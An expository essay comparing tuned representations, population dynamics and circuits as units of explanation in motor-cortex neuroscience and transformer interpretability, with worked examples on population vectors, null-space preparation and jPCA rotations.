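# Representations or dynamics as the unit of analysis in brains and language models

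## What is being compared: tuning, trajectories and circuits

Brains and language models (neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text) are both large networks of simple units, and measuring what the units do is much easier than explaining it. Systems neuroscience works on this problem in brains, and interpretability research works on it in artificial networks. Researchers within each field disagree about the *unit of analysis*, the kind of thing an explanation should start from. Some start from what the activity encodes, such as the direction of a planned reach or the language of a sentence. Others start from the rule by which one pattern of activity leads to the next, or from the connections between units. The choice affects what they record, which models they fit to the data, and when they consider an explanation complete.

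### Two neurons on a page

A neuron signals mostly by brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and its *firing rate* is the number of spikes it emits per second. In an invented example, neurons A and B each fire 20 times a second at rest. On a graph with A's rate on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the pair's rates at any moment are a single point. This graph is the pair's *state space*. A hundred neurons need a hundred axes, which can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. Experimenters get these points by counting spikes in short windows of, say, ten milliseconds, and the points in order form a path, or *trajectory*.

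Suppose neuron A fires at 30 just before a leftward arm reach and at 10 just before a rightward one, while neuron B stays at 20. The dependence of A's rate on reach direction is called *tuning*. Now suppose the two rates change in steps. At each step, B's new deviation from 20 equals A's previous deviation, and A's new deviation is the negative of B's previous one. This rule is the pair's *dynamics*. It takes the pair from (30, 20) to (20, 30), (10, 20), (20, 10) and back to (30, 20), and these four states lie on a circle around (20, 20). If the pair starts at (10, 20), the state before a rightward reach, it follows the same circle half a turn out of step. If it starts at (20, 20), it stays there, so that state is a *fixed point*. The rule could come from two connections of equal strength, with A exciting B and B inhibiting A.

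Even in this toy example, it is hard to infer direction or connections from recordings. Halfway round the circle for a leftward reach, the pair is at (10, 20), the same state that precedes a rightward reach, so A's rate doesn't reliably indicate direction unless the time is also known. The circle also proves little about the connections between A and B. If both were cut and an unrecorded third region drove A and B through the same four pairs of rates, the recordings would be identical.

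Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, give the two descriptions as equations. Tuning makes the rate of neuron *i* a function of things outside it:

x_i(t) = r_i(param₁(t), param₂(t), …)

Dynamics makes the change in the whole population's state x a function of that state and of the input u:

dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t))

Their example is a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. The starting state and the equation of motion determine its whole path. A push with a finger is an input. It forces the pendulum off that path, and afterwards the pendulum follows the same equation from its new state. A system whose equation stays the same from step to step is *autonomous*. In the neural case, f combines the circuitry between cells and the processes inside them, so a researcher could in principle know f quite well without knowing which cells connect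 to which.

### The same picture inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all earlier layers. These numbers are *activations*, which change with every text and correspond roughly to firing rates. The *weights* are numbers fixed by training that determine what each layer computes, and they correspond to the strengths of connections between neurons.

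In a stream with only two entries, a token might start at (1, 0). The first layer adds (−1, 1), which moves it to (0, 1), and the second adds (−1, −1), which moves it to (−1, 0). These steps cover half of the neurons' circle. But each layer has its own weights, so the second need not apply the same rule as the first, whereas A and B follow one rule throughout.

Another difference is that each axis of a brain's state space corresponds to a cell, while the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream space, along with every weight matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason interpretability researchers look for meaning in directions through the space and largely ignore single entries of the stream.

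A transformer also has two dimensions that could count as time, its layers and the text, and a trajectory along one is no evidence about a trajectory along the other. A token's stream changes from layer to layer (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers). The state at each layer is compact, but the rule that updates it can change at every layer. To write text, the model produces a token, appends it, and runs again, and its attention layers carry information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the newest. The weights stay the same from token to token, but the state has to include everything that attention can still reach, which grows with the text.

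### First-level explainers

In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer proposed a way to say what people disagree about when they argue over units of analysis. A good explanation of why a window broke mentions the speed and hardness of the ball and the brittleness of the glass, which are first-level explainers. How somebody threw the ball explains its speed, and the molecular structure of the glass explains its brittleness, so these are second-level explainers. They are real, but explaining a first-level explainer does not make them first-level explainers themselves.

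Barack and Krakauer distinguished two views in neuroscience by what each treats as fundamental to explaining cognition. On the *Sherringtonian* view, named after Charles Sherrington for his work on reflexes, cognition results from nodes, usually single neurons, that transform signals and pass them along specific connections. On the *Hopfieldian* view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, cognition results from representational spaces formed by populations of neurons, and from movement within those spaces or transformations between them. The connections between particular cells then belong to a second level of explanation.

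They explain one experiment both ways. A monkey watches a field of dots, some of which drift together, and reports the direction of the drift with an eye movement. In the Sherringtonian explanation, motion-sensitive neurons in one visual area send signals to neurons in a parietal area, which add up the evidence until it crosses a threshold and triggers the choice. In the Hopfieldian explanation, a point in the visual population's state space represents the motion, and evidence is added up at the level of the population. Some evidence supports the Hopfieldian explanation, since many of the parietal neurons do not accumulate anything individually, although a combination of their activity does.

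Barack and Krakauer reject reading this as a contrast between single neurons and populations. A Sherringtonian can discuss populations as long as the connections among their neurons provide the explanation, and a Hopfieldian can accept that one cell sometimes drives the rest.

The Hopfieldian view, which favours state spaces and trajectories, is itself representational, so the dispute is not over whether representations exist. Neuroscientists ordinarily use "representation" for a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that the system uses to guide what it does. That loose sense is enough for most of the dispute, but Barack and Krakauer use a stricter one. For them, a representation must be about something, must be capable of being wrong, and must be able to occur without its usual cause. Activity that appears whenever a subject sees a picture of an aeroplane would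 not yet qualify; they would also want to find it when the subject is only planning a trip. They argue that the Sherringtonian view handles such representations badly because it allows only individual nodes to carry meaning. On that view, a wave for help and a wave hello would each need a separate circuit, even if the arm moves identically.

They do allow for systems that represent nothing. In their account of reaching, a plan is a representation that sets the starting state of a second, non-representational system, which then runs from that state.

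The Hopfieldian view also has to explain why the brain has such elaborate and specific connections if they are secondary. Barack and Krakauer answer that wiring explains the dynamics of each region, and the dynamics explain the behaviour. This answer is consistent, but it leaves much still to be worked out. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the programme of a conference workshop that had both men among its organisers and speakers, lists what the approach had yet to account for: the different roles of different cell types, the usefulness of tuning curves, and the mechanisms that produce representational spaces.

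Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied both views to language models in *Representation Engineering*. They classed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, as Sherringtonian, and their own approach, which finds and adjusts representations of concepts such as honesty, as Hopfieldian. One of their arguments is that a purely circuit-based account is incompatible with the finding that some deep networks still work after researchers remove entire layers. This finding does not rule out such an account, because a circuit with backup parts would also survive losing layers.

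The sorting is also awkward. Mechanistic interpretability often uses directions spread over many units as its nodes, which sounds Hopfieldian, but then departs from that view by tracing the weights between them. Zou and colleagues' basic method fits a linear model to activations from carefully designed prompts and returns a vector for the concept. This gives a representational space but doesn't describe movement through it, which is the other half of the Hopfieldian view.

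### Content, motion and wiring

Three questions help distinguish the positions: what a state stands for (*content*), what state comes next (*motion*), and which connections produce that next state (*wiring*). Any serious explanation will probably need something from each, and the dispute is about which belongs at the first level of explanation.

Neuroscientists can answer all three questions at the resolution of single cells in one animal, the fruit fly. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, describe the fly's sense of heading. In a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain, only a small group of neighbouring neurons is active at a time, and the position of this bump of activity tracks the direction the fly is facing (content). The bump moves round the ring when the fly turns, and there is only ever one, since the first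 disappears when experimenters use light to create a second (motion). Local excitation sustains the bump, while another set of cells with lopsided connections shifts it clockwise or anticlockwise (wiring). Theorists predicted this arrangement more than twenty years before anyone could check it against the anatomy.

Mice show why the questions need to stay separate. The activity of their heading cells also lies on a ring in state space. This ring is an example of a *manifold*, a curved and usually low-dimensional surface on which activity stays. But the cells are scattered across several brain regions, and nobody has found the circuit. Models can produce the same ring from local excitation or from structured inhibition, so the ring does not reveal the wiring. Langdon and colleagues note that an anatomical map, in turn, narrows down the possible activity without settling which patterns will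 occur.

Some neuroscientists focus on tuning, others on trajectories and others on circuits, but they rarely debate all three together. In motor cortex, the dispute has mostly been between tuning and trajectories. The older tradition explains cells by their tuning and pools them into readouts such as the population vector, an estimate of reach direction. The newer one looks for rules that describe how population activity changes over time, sometimes with jPCA, a method for finding planes in which that activity rotates. In research on decisions and memory, the dispute is more often between manifolds and circuits. The main advantage of circuit models is that they are easy to refute. As *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* explains, a model with explicit connections predicts how both trajectories and behaviour should change when somebody alters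 those connections. The weakness of hand-built circuits is that their neurons are far more uniform than those in cortex.

Language-model research is divided differently. Researchers interested in content look for *features*, variables that the model supposedly computes with. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers interested in wiring trace *circuits*, sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. The two approaches are mostly compatible, since features can serve as the nodes of a circuit. Work on dynamics stands apart from both. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) divide the field into semantic interpretation, the study of what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs, usually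 described as circuits. They have no separate category for the path of the model's state, as distinct from the weights that produce it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of explanatory object as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels above and below. Their examples support different choices. In prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons, which counts against the single cell as the unit. In some image networks, though, single units have a readable meaning, and altering them changes the output. Sparse autoencoders from separate training runs may learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces, which suggests that the stable object there is larger than a feature.

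### What an experimenter can see and change

Neuroscientists can record only a small sample of the brain's neurons. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, mentions hundreds or thousands of signals recorded at once, while a human brain has many billions of neurons. Input from unrecorded regions is mostly unknown, and so is most of the wiring. Vyas and colleagues explicitly leave hidden neurons and changes in the connections out of their equation of motion, and the firing rates in it are themselves estimated from spikes. The true f in the equation is also unknown. A common workaround is to train an artificial recurrent network to reproduce the recordings or perform the animal's task, and then to analyse that network instead of the brain. Even if the analysis is excellent, its findings may not hold for the brain.

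*Interpretability vs Neuroscience (2021)*, an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists ways in which those networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same units as often as they like. They can read all the weights, whereas a map of a brain's connections would leave out how strong each one is and whether it excites or inhibits. They can also silence any unit, set it to any value, or rewrite individual weights, and colleagues elsewhere can work on the identical network. In the toy example of two neurons, it was impossible to rule out an explanation involving an unrecorded third region, but that problem hardly arises in a transformer because the experimenter has every input.

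Neuroscientists can also intervene, though more crudely, and even crude interventions can sometimes reveal a lot. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to hold a planned movement in mind during a delay. Briefly silencing the relevant motor area in one hemisphere pushed the population's activity off its trajectory, but it soon returned. When both sides were silenced, the activity stayed displaced until the delay ended. These results show, without a wiring diagram, that each side can sustain the plan and correct the other.

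Complete access to a network is less help in identifying its circuits than one might hope. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the two fields' exchange of methods, cites results showing that a full account of a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even thirty units can be silenced in about a billion combinations. Single interventions can also mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. Something similar happens in language models within a single run. When an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, is removed, later components may partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's contribution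 with the rest of the network's response to its removal.

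## The case for tuned representations in motor cortex

The motor cortex, on the brain's surface, sends movement commands to the muscles through the spinal cord. On the representational view, its activity stands for features of the coming movement, such as the direction and speed of the hand. Each cell carries this information roughly, the population as a whole carries it precisely, and circuits further down turn it into muscle contractions. Most of the support for this view comes from experiments in which monkeys reached for lights.

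### From broad tuning to a precise direction

Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements and Cell Discharge*, trained four monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights in a circle around it. They studied 323 cells that were active in this task. Of these, 241 fired most for one direction, the cell's *preferred direction*, and less and less for directions further away from it. Only one cell fired for a single direction and no other. For about three quarters of the 241, a cosine described the relation well:

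rate = b + k cos(θ − θ_pref)

Here θ is the direction of the reach, θ_pref is the preferred direction, b is the cell's average rate across directions, and k is how far the rate rises above b for a reach in the preferred direction. One of their cells fired at an average of 32 spikes a second, and its rate rose by about 23 spikes a second for reaches in its preferred direction, 161 degrees.

A cosine is a broad curve, so one cell's firing rate is a poor guide to direction. The rate is also ambiguous, since reaches 60 degrees to either side of the preferred direction produce the same rate. Georgopoulos and his co-workers addressed both problems with the *population vector*, which is the sum of one arrow from each cell. Each arrow lies along the cell's preferred direction, and its length is the cell's rate minus b. If that difference is negative, the arrow points the opposite way.

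Take four invented cells that prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with b = 20 and k = 10, and a reach at 30 degrees:

| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus b | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The sum is an arrow about 17.3 across and 10 up, which points to 30 degrees even though no cell prefers that direction. But the method depends on an even spread of preferred directions. If a second cell preferring 0 degrees joined the four, the sum would point to about 21 degrees.

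In 1986 Georgopoulos and two co-workers extended the population vector method to reaches in three dimensions. They used 224 tuned cells, whose preferred directions were spread evenly enough for the vector to point close to the direction in which the hand moved. In the 1982 experiment, the tuning was present before the first change in muscle activity, about 80 milliseconds before the hand moved, so it was not just a response to the arm's movement.

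Georgopoulos and colleagues also proposed how the brain might use such a code. In their account, a target defines a desired path for the hand, groups of motor cortical cells can each drive the hand along some path, and the brain learns through practice to match the desired path to the cells that can produce it. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this matching, and that their task partly confounded the direction of movement with the direction of force.

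### Speed, lags and brain-computer interfaces

The cosine law assigns one average rate to a whole reach, but the hand speeds up and slows down on the way. Moran and Schwartz (1999), in *Motor Cortical Representation of Speed and Direction During Reaching*, extended the law to follow the hand from moment to moment. Their monkeys slid a finger across a touchscreen, and they fitted an equation of this form to the (square-rooted) rates of 1,039 cells:

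rate(t − τ) = b₀ + speed(t) × [bₙ + k cos(θ(t) − θ_pref)]

The term bₙ lets speed raise a cell's firing rate regardless of direction. The lag τ is the time from a cell's activity to the movement it matches. Each cell had its own lag, with activity falling anywhere from 250 milliseconds before the movement to 125 milliseconds after it. In primary motor cortex the most common lag was 125 milliseconds and the median was 75, while the averaged activity of the population led the hand by 145. When each cell had its own lag, the model explained 68% of the variance in the median cell's activity, compared with 54% when every cell had a lag of 145 milliseconds. The variable lags clearly improve the fit, but they also give the model a good deal of freedom, and a cell whose activity matches a movement only after it has happened can't be commanding that movement.

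In the equation, speed multiplies the tuning, so the population vector grows longer when the hand moves faster. In the four-cell example, raising k from 10 to 15 makes the summed arrow 50% longer without turning it. Adding 10 spikes a second to every cell doesn't change the summed arrow, because opposite arrows cancel. Moran and Schwartz used this to explain some awkward findings by other groups, in which single cells changed their preferred directions but the population vector did not. If a monkey moves faster towards some targets than others, for instance, a cell's preferred direction will seem to shift, but the population vector will change only in length.

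In the most impressive test, reported in *Motor Cortical Activity During Drawing Movements* (Moran and Schwartz, 1999), monkeys traced spirals with a finger. The cells' preferred directions had been estimated from straight reaches, yet the population vectors, joined tip to tail, reproduced the spiral. The vectors' correlation with the hand's velocity was 0.97 for spirals drawn inwards and 0.96 for spirals drawn outwards. A description fitted to one task had carried over to another, which is much better evidence than a good fit to the original data. However, the test included only cells whose activity during the straight reaches fitted cosine tuning well. The delay between cortical activity and hand movement also grew as the curve got tighter, and delays in the muscles and joints did not account for this.

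This line of work also produced brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a robotic arm. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022) explain in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* that the population vector suits this purpose because a computer can recalculate it in every short time window. According to Schroeder, Perkins and colleagues (2022) in *Cortical Control of Virtual Self-Motion Using Task-Specific Subspaces*, early interfaces for reaching used the supposed tuning to hand velocity to infer intended movement from firing rates. Such interfaces have since succeeded in monkeys and in human trials. The decoding argument for tuning is that a device relying on these correlations in real time would not work if they were a fluke of one laboratory's analysis.

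### Cells that do not keep their tuning

If a cell represents rightward movement, it should do so during planning as well as during the movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, found that a cell's tuning during preparation was only weakly correlated with its tuning during movement. This contradicted the common assumption that planning activity is a weaker form of movement activity, too weak to activate the muscles. Some cells even reverse their preference between the two periods. Wang and colleagues also describe a cell whose activity led the hand during slow reaches but lagged behind it in some directions during fast ones, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed lag per cell.

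Georgopoulos and his co-workers reported that the population vector still points the right way while a monkey is waiting to move. Defenders of tuned representations can cite this finding, but it supports them less than it seems to, because the vector can be correct even when many of its cells are labelled with the wrong preferred directions. Suppose that 60 of 100 cells keep their preferred directions between planning and moving and 40 reverse them, with the directions in both groups evenly spread. The reversed cells cancel most of the others, leaving a vector a fifth as long that points in exactly the right direction.

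The same cells also respond to several variables at once. *Motor cortical representation of position and velocity during reaching*, a study of 978 neurons, found that single cells add signals for hand position and hand velocity, with weights that change during the reach. Researchers can include this in the tuning equation, along with terms for posture, load and acceleration. Wang and colleagues object that the result is an ever more complicated description that doesn't generalise. They also report a more favourable reading, that mixed responses are useful because a simple weighted sum of the population's activity can extract any variable that matters for a task. Both points seem right. A population code can work with mixed responses, but mixing makes it hard to say what any one cell represents.

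In 1992 the physiologist Eberhard Fetz questioned whether single neurons recognisably code movement parameters at all. He complained, among other things, that researchers tend to pick out the cells with a clear relation to the task and ignore the rest. In *Saving the baby*, a reply to his critics, he proposed testing whether a cell said to code direction still follows direction when the required force or the arm's position in space changes. Few motor cortical cells seemed to pass, and fewer did as experimenters added conditions.

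Fetz's doubt was narrower than some critics supposed. He regarded single-cell recordings as essential and accepted that cells could code movement parameters in principle. Some cells with connections to motor neurons even tracked steady muscle force better than the muscle fibres' own motor neurons did. Some critics held that cells whose responses did not fit such a code did no harm because the cells that did fit outnumbered them. Fetz replied that in simulated networks, where one can trace every connection, units with apparently wrong responses may cancel each other's errors and contribute properly to the output. On this account, discarding such cells as noise would leave out part of the mechanism.

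### How muscle control could imitate tuning

Even a cell that passed Fetz's test for direction might owe its tuning to something more mundane. A muscle's force depends on how strongly nerves activate it, but also on its length and on how fast it is shortening. A muscle that shortens quickly produces less force for the same activation. In 2000 Emanuel Todorov, then at University College London, built a model in which motor cortical cells do nothing but activate groups of muscles. To move the hand, they have to supply enough activation to accelerate the arm, plus extra to make up for the force that the muscles lose by moving. If each cell's arrow points where its muscles pull the hand, the sum is roughly

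population vector = external force + m × acceleration + b × velocity + k × position

where position is the distance from the centre of the workspace. (The full version corrects the external force for the geometry of the arm.) Todorov set m to 1 kilogram, b to 10 newton-seconds per metre and k to 50 newtons per metre, approximate values for a human arm.

In a smooth 10-centimetre reach that lasts half a second, the hand's speed peaks at nearly 0.4 metres a second, so the velocity term reaches almost 4 newtons. Acceleration peaks at about 2.3 metres per second squared, which contributes only 2.3 newtons. Activity that only drives muscles would therefore contain a large signal resembling hand velocity. The position term grows to 5 newtons by the end of the reach, and the study of 978 neurons found cells that add position to velocity.

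The model may also explain the spirals. On a tight curve, the hand accelerates strongly towards the inside, the direction in which its velocity is about to turn. This acceleration swings the population vector ahead of the hand and makes the delay look longer. On a gentle curve, the position term, which points outwards, dominates and holds the vector back.

Moran and Schwartz replied that the model treated inactive muscles as springs, so a relaxed arm would float at chest height. They also argued that the effect of curvature came entirely from the dubious position term. Todorov repeated the analysis with a detailed muscle model, in which force did depend on activation, and got much the same curve. I think that is a good answer to the objection about springs.

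A better argument comes from their recordings, in which the muscles mostly preferred upward movements while the preferred directions of cortical cells were spread evenly. Faster movement also raised the cells' activity in every direction, which was not true of the muscles. But the screen stood upright, so the muscles had to hold the arm against gravity, and an earlier experiment on a nearly horizontal surface had found that muscles' preferred directions were evenly spread too. Todorov's model also constrains only the population's summed output, which many different patterns across cells can produce.

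Georgopoulos and James Ashe defended a different result, that target direction was the best single predictor for 47% of cells. Todorov had run the same kind of analysis on artificial cells with no separate signal for direction, and it labelled 43% of them directional. He attributed part of this to a square-root transformation of the firing rates. When Georgopoulos and Ashe removed the transformation from their own analysis, the share of directional cells fell only from 47% to 43%. But the method still mislabelled 26% of the artificial cells without the transformation, so their check did not rule out bias.

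A cleaner way to separate muscles from movements is to change the limb's posture, so that different muscles produce the same movement. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys moved the wrist in three postures. About half of the neurons kept a stable preferred direction. This is awkward for both the view that motor cortex codes only muscles and the view that it codes only movements. Todorov's model shows that tuning would appear without a code for velocity, but it doesn't rule out such a code.

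### Decoding a variable and computing with it

An experimenter can decode a variable if neural activity varies reliably with it. For the circuit to compute with the variable, later stages must use that information, so that changing the relevant part of the activity produces a matching change in movement. In Todorov's model, an experimenter could decode hand velocity from the cortex quite well, even though nothing in the spinal cord extracts it.

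Brain-computer interfaces make it easy to miss the difference between a signal that can be decoded from motor cortex and one that the spinal cord uses. When a program converts the population vector into cursor velocity, the cortex does control the cursor through a velocity signal, but only because an engineer wrote the program that way. The spinal cord may use the same spikes differently.

Schroeder and colleagues showed that good decoding implies little about tuning. Two monkeys turned a hand pedal to travel along a virtual track, stopping at targets two, four or seven turns away. The usual correlation between neural activity and hand velocity was essentially absent. A weighted sum of the activity could still recover the hand's movement, but only from small components that noise easily obscures. The researchers instead combined several of the largest components nonlinearly to estimate how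 the monkey meant to move along the track. After 50 training trials a day, the monkeys used the brain-computer interface to move along the track almost as successfully as with the pedal, and barely seemed to notice the switch.

A defender of tuning can accept all of this and say that the motor cortex represents velocity during reaching and something else during cycling. The cosine law then still describes reaches, but it can't explain why the same region, moving the same arm, follows it during reaching and not during cycling.

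## The case for population dynamics

The dynamical view starts from how motor cortex could generate a movement, and leaves open what its cells represent. Muscles need patterns of activation that rise and fall over several hundred milliseconds. On this view, the population of cells produces those patterns through its own dynamics, meaning that its current activity largely determines what it does next. A cell's firing rate may follow hand velocity during some movements, but only because the activity that drives the muscles happens to resemble velocity then. If so, it is not very surprising that the resemblance disappears when a monkey turns a pedal.

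### A starting state and a rule

The view amounts to two equations:

dx/dt = h(x(t)) + u(t)

m(t) = G[x(t)]

The first is the earlier equation of motion for a population's state x, with the input u from other areas added to the rule h. The muscle activity m depends on x through G, which covers everything between the cortex and the muscles. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* explains that G may contain sophisticated controllers, but that the account treats it as fixed for simplicity and so ignores learning in the spinal cord.

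After a target appears and before the reach starts, inputs push the population to a state that suits the coming movement. The state then changes according to the rule, and G turns its path into muscle activity. A different reach starts from a different state but follows the same rule. A preparatory state doesn't have to resemble the activity it leads to.

Monkeys in these experiments usually have to wait for a go signal, but preparatory activity also occurs when they don't have to wait. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared reaches after a go signal with reaches that monkeys began in their own time and with nearly automatic ones. In all three cases, the population passed through a similar preparatory state for each direction before the movement pattern began. In the nearly automatic reaches, preparation preceded the movement pattern by only a few tens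 of milliseconds. Before self-initiated reaches, preparatory activity grew and was strongest just before the arm moved, whereas activity that held movement back should have weakened by then.

### Preparing without moving

Motor cortex can drive the muscles and still prepare a reach without moving the arm, if the preparatory changes in firing cancel out in the signal the muscles receive. Neurons A and B each fire 20 times a second at rest. If a muscle responds only to the sum of their rates, the pair can prepare one reach at (30, 10) and another at (10, 30) without moving the muscle, because the sum stays at 40. If the pair moves to (30, 30), the sum rises to 60 and the muscle contracts. Directions in state space that leave the readout unchanged are *output-null*, and directions that change it are *output-potent*. Usually, many directions are null. If ten muscles each read a different weighted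 sum of a hundred cells, activity can still vary in ninety dimensions without affecting any of the muscles.

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, looked for this arrangement in monkeys that waited before making straight or curved reaches. During the wait, changes in population activity largely cancelled out in the weighted sums that predicted muscle activity. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, suggest that the same principle applies between brain areas. Preparatory activity is weaker in primary motor cortex than in the premotor cortex that projects to it, probably because much of the premotor activity lies in directions that don't affect primary motor cortex.

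Other mechanisms could keep the arm still. Preparatory activity might be too weak to activate the muscles, as researchers long assumed. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, argues that the newer null-space model appears to contradict some earlier results. Inhibitory cells might also act as a gate. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* reports no such gate among the cells it sampled, although the electrodes could have missed a rare class of cells.

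Staying in the null space also takes some control. In the model from *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity eventually settled there, but small departures from it beforehand made the simulated hand drift unless the model explicitly penalised them. The null-space explanation may not hold for every motor area. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) found that preparatory changes in firing predicted the movement in a region that controls smooth eye movements. They propose that this region sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so its activity can rise while the eyes are still.

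### Rotations in reaching monkeys

The best-known evidence for the dynamical view comes from *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012). Rhythmic neural activity drives swimming and walking, and the researchers wondered whether reaching relies on something similar. They first confirmed that the population state rotates in the nervous system of a leech producing its swimming pattern and in the premotor cortex of a monkey walking on a treadmill. Those rotations are unsurprising because swimming and walking are repetitive movements, unlike reaching.

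Four monkeys reached for targets on an upright screen after a delay. Two made straight reaches, fast or slow depending on the colour of the target. The other two made a mixture of straight reaches and reaches that curved around barriers. The researchers used conventional electrodes to record 469 single neurons in motor and premotor cortex, and implanted arrays to record 364 more signals, each from one or more cells. Each of the nine data sets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, or *conditions*. For each neuron and condition, the researchers averaged the firing rate over repeated trials, then selected 200 milliseconds of activity, starting just before the rapid change that precedes movement.

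They designed jPCA to find any rotation in these averages. It works in five steps:

1. Scale the rates so that the most active neurons don't dominate. At every moment, subtract each neuron's average over all conditions, which leaves only the differences between conditions.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in state space along which the data vary most. Keep the first six, so that each state x becomes a list of six numbers.
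3. Estimate dx/dt from the difference between successive states, 10 milliseconds apart.
4. Find the matrix M that best fits dx/dt = Mx, while requiring M to be *skew-symmetric*, which means that each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.
5. Calculate the eigenvalues of M. They come in three imaginary pairs, ±iω, and each pair belongs to a plane in which the state turns at ω radians per second. The pair with the largest ω gives the first jPCA plane.

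In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric M allows only this rule:

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The first coordinate pushes the second up and the second pushes the first down, just as neuron A excited B while B inhibited A. The velocity is always at right angles to the state, so the state circles the centre at a constant distance.

At 2.8 turns a second (2.8 Hz), ω is about 17.6 radians per second, so the state turns by about 200 degrees in 200 milliseconds. From (1, 0) it reaches (0, 1) after 89 milliseconds and (−1, 0) after 179, and ends near (−0.93, −0.37). The 2.8 Hz figure comes from a model that the researchers fitted to muscle activity. The neural rotations reached about 2.5 Hz, or half a turn in 200 milliseconds.

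In every data set, the neural state rotated in the same direction across conditions, even when the reaches went or curved in opposite directions. The preparatory state determined where each rotation began. On average, the first plane of rotation captured 28% of the variance, about as much as the second and third principal components together (29%). The data sets usually had two or three such planes, with rotations at different frequencies, and together these planes captured 50–70% of the variance. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* reports similar rotations in two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the motor neurons, who were moving a cursor with a finger.

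### Could a tuned population rotate too?

A skew-symmetric matrix can describe only rotation, so jPCA returns a "best" plane of rotation for any data. The controls are therefore important. When Churchland and colleagues shuffled their data to destroy the structure, the rotations disappeared. They also found that the skew-symmetric M fit the neural data nearly as well as an unconstrained matrix did, so rotation accounted for most of what any linear rule could explain.

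They then built artificial populations to see whether tuning alone would produce the rotation. One followed Moran and Schwartz's scheme, with cells tuned to the direction and speed of the hand. The other combined position, velocity and acceleration, with weights adapted from Todorov's model of muscle control, and added jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They matched both to the real recordings in firing rates, noise, and numbers of cells and trials. Neither population's activity rotated consistently, and neither did the recorded activity of the monkeys' muscles. In a pure rotation, the angle between the state and its velocity is 90 degrees. The angles in the neural data clustered near 90 degrees, while those for the tuned populations and the muscles clustered slightly above zero.

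Rotations in neural activity could drive the muscles even though muscle activity itself doesn't rotate. The researchers showed that the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle, could be reproduced as the sum of two brief rotations, for example one at 2.8 Hz and one at 0.3 Hz. The frequencies stayed fixed within a data set, and only the size and starting phase of each rotation changed from reach to reach. The fits correlated with the real muscle activity at 0.97 to 0.99. This shows that such a scheme could work, but not that the spinal cord uses it.

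This model also predicts, unexpectedly, that faster reaches should involve larger rotations but not quicker ones. A population that simply tracked the hand should rotate more quickly during faster reaches. The recordings were consistent with the model. In one monkey, the largest ω was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones, and in another it was 12.2 and 13.5.

These controls make a strong case against the particular tuned populations the researchers simulated, but they can't exclude every tuned population. Later reanalyses also cast doubt on how much the rotations prove, partly because *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports them in sensory cortex too. Churchland and colleagues left open whether the circuit that produces the rotations lies within motor cortex or loops through the spinal cord and deeper brain regions.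 Feedback from the moving arm can't explain roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the rotations, because the hand hasn't moved yet.

### Why single cells look irregular

Rotation would explain much of the disorder that was a problem for the tuning account. For example, two reaches might have preparatory states at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) that both rotate at 2.8 Hz. A cell whose rate follows the first coordinate fires more for the first reach during preparation, shows no preference 89 milliseconds into the rotation, and prefers the second reach at 179 milliseconds. A cell that follows the second coordinate has no preference during preparation and a strong one at 89 milliseconds. On a tuning account, the first cell reverses its code halfway through and the second does not encode the plan, whereas on the dynamical account both cells reflect the same rotation along different axes.

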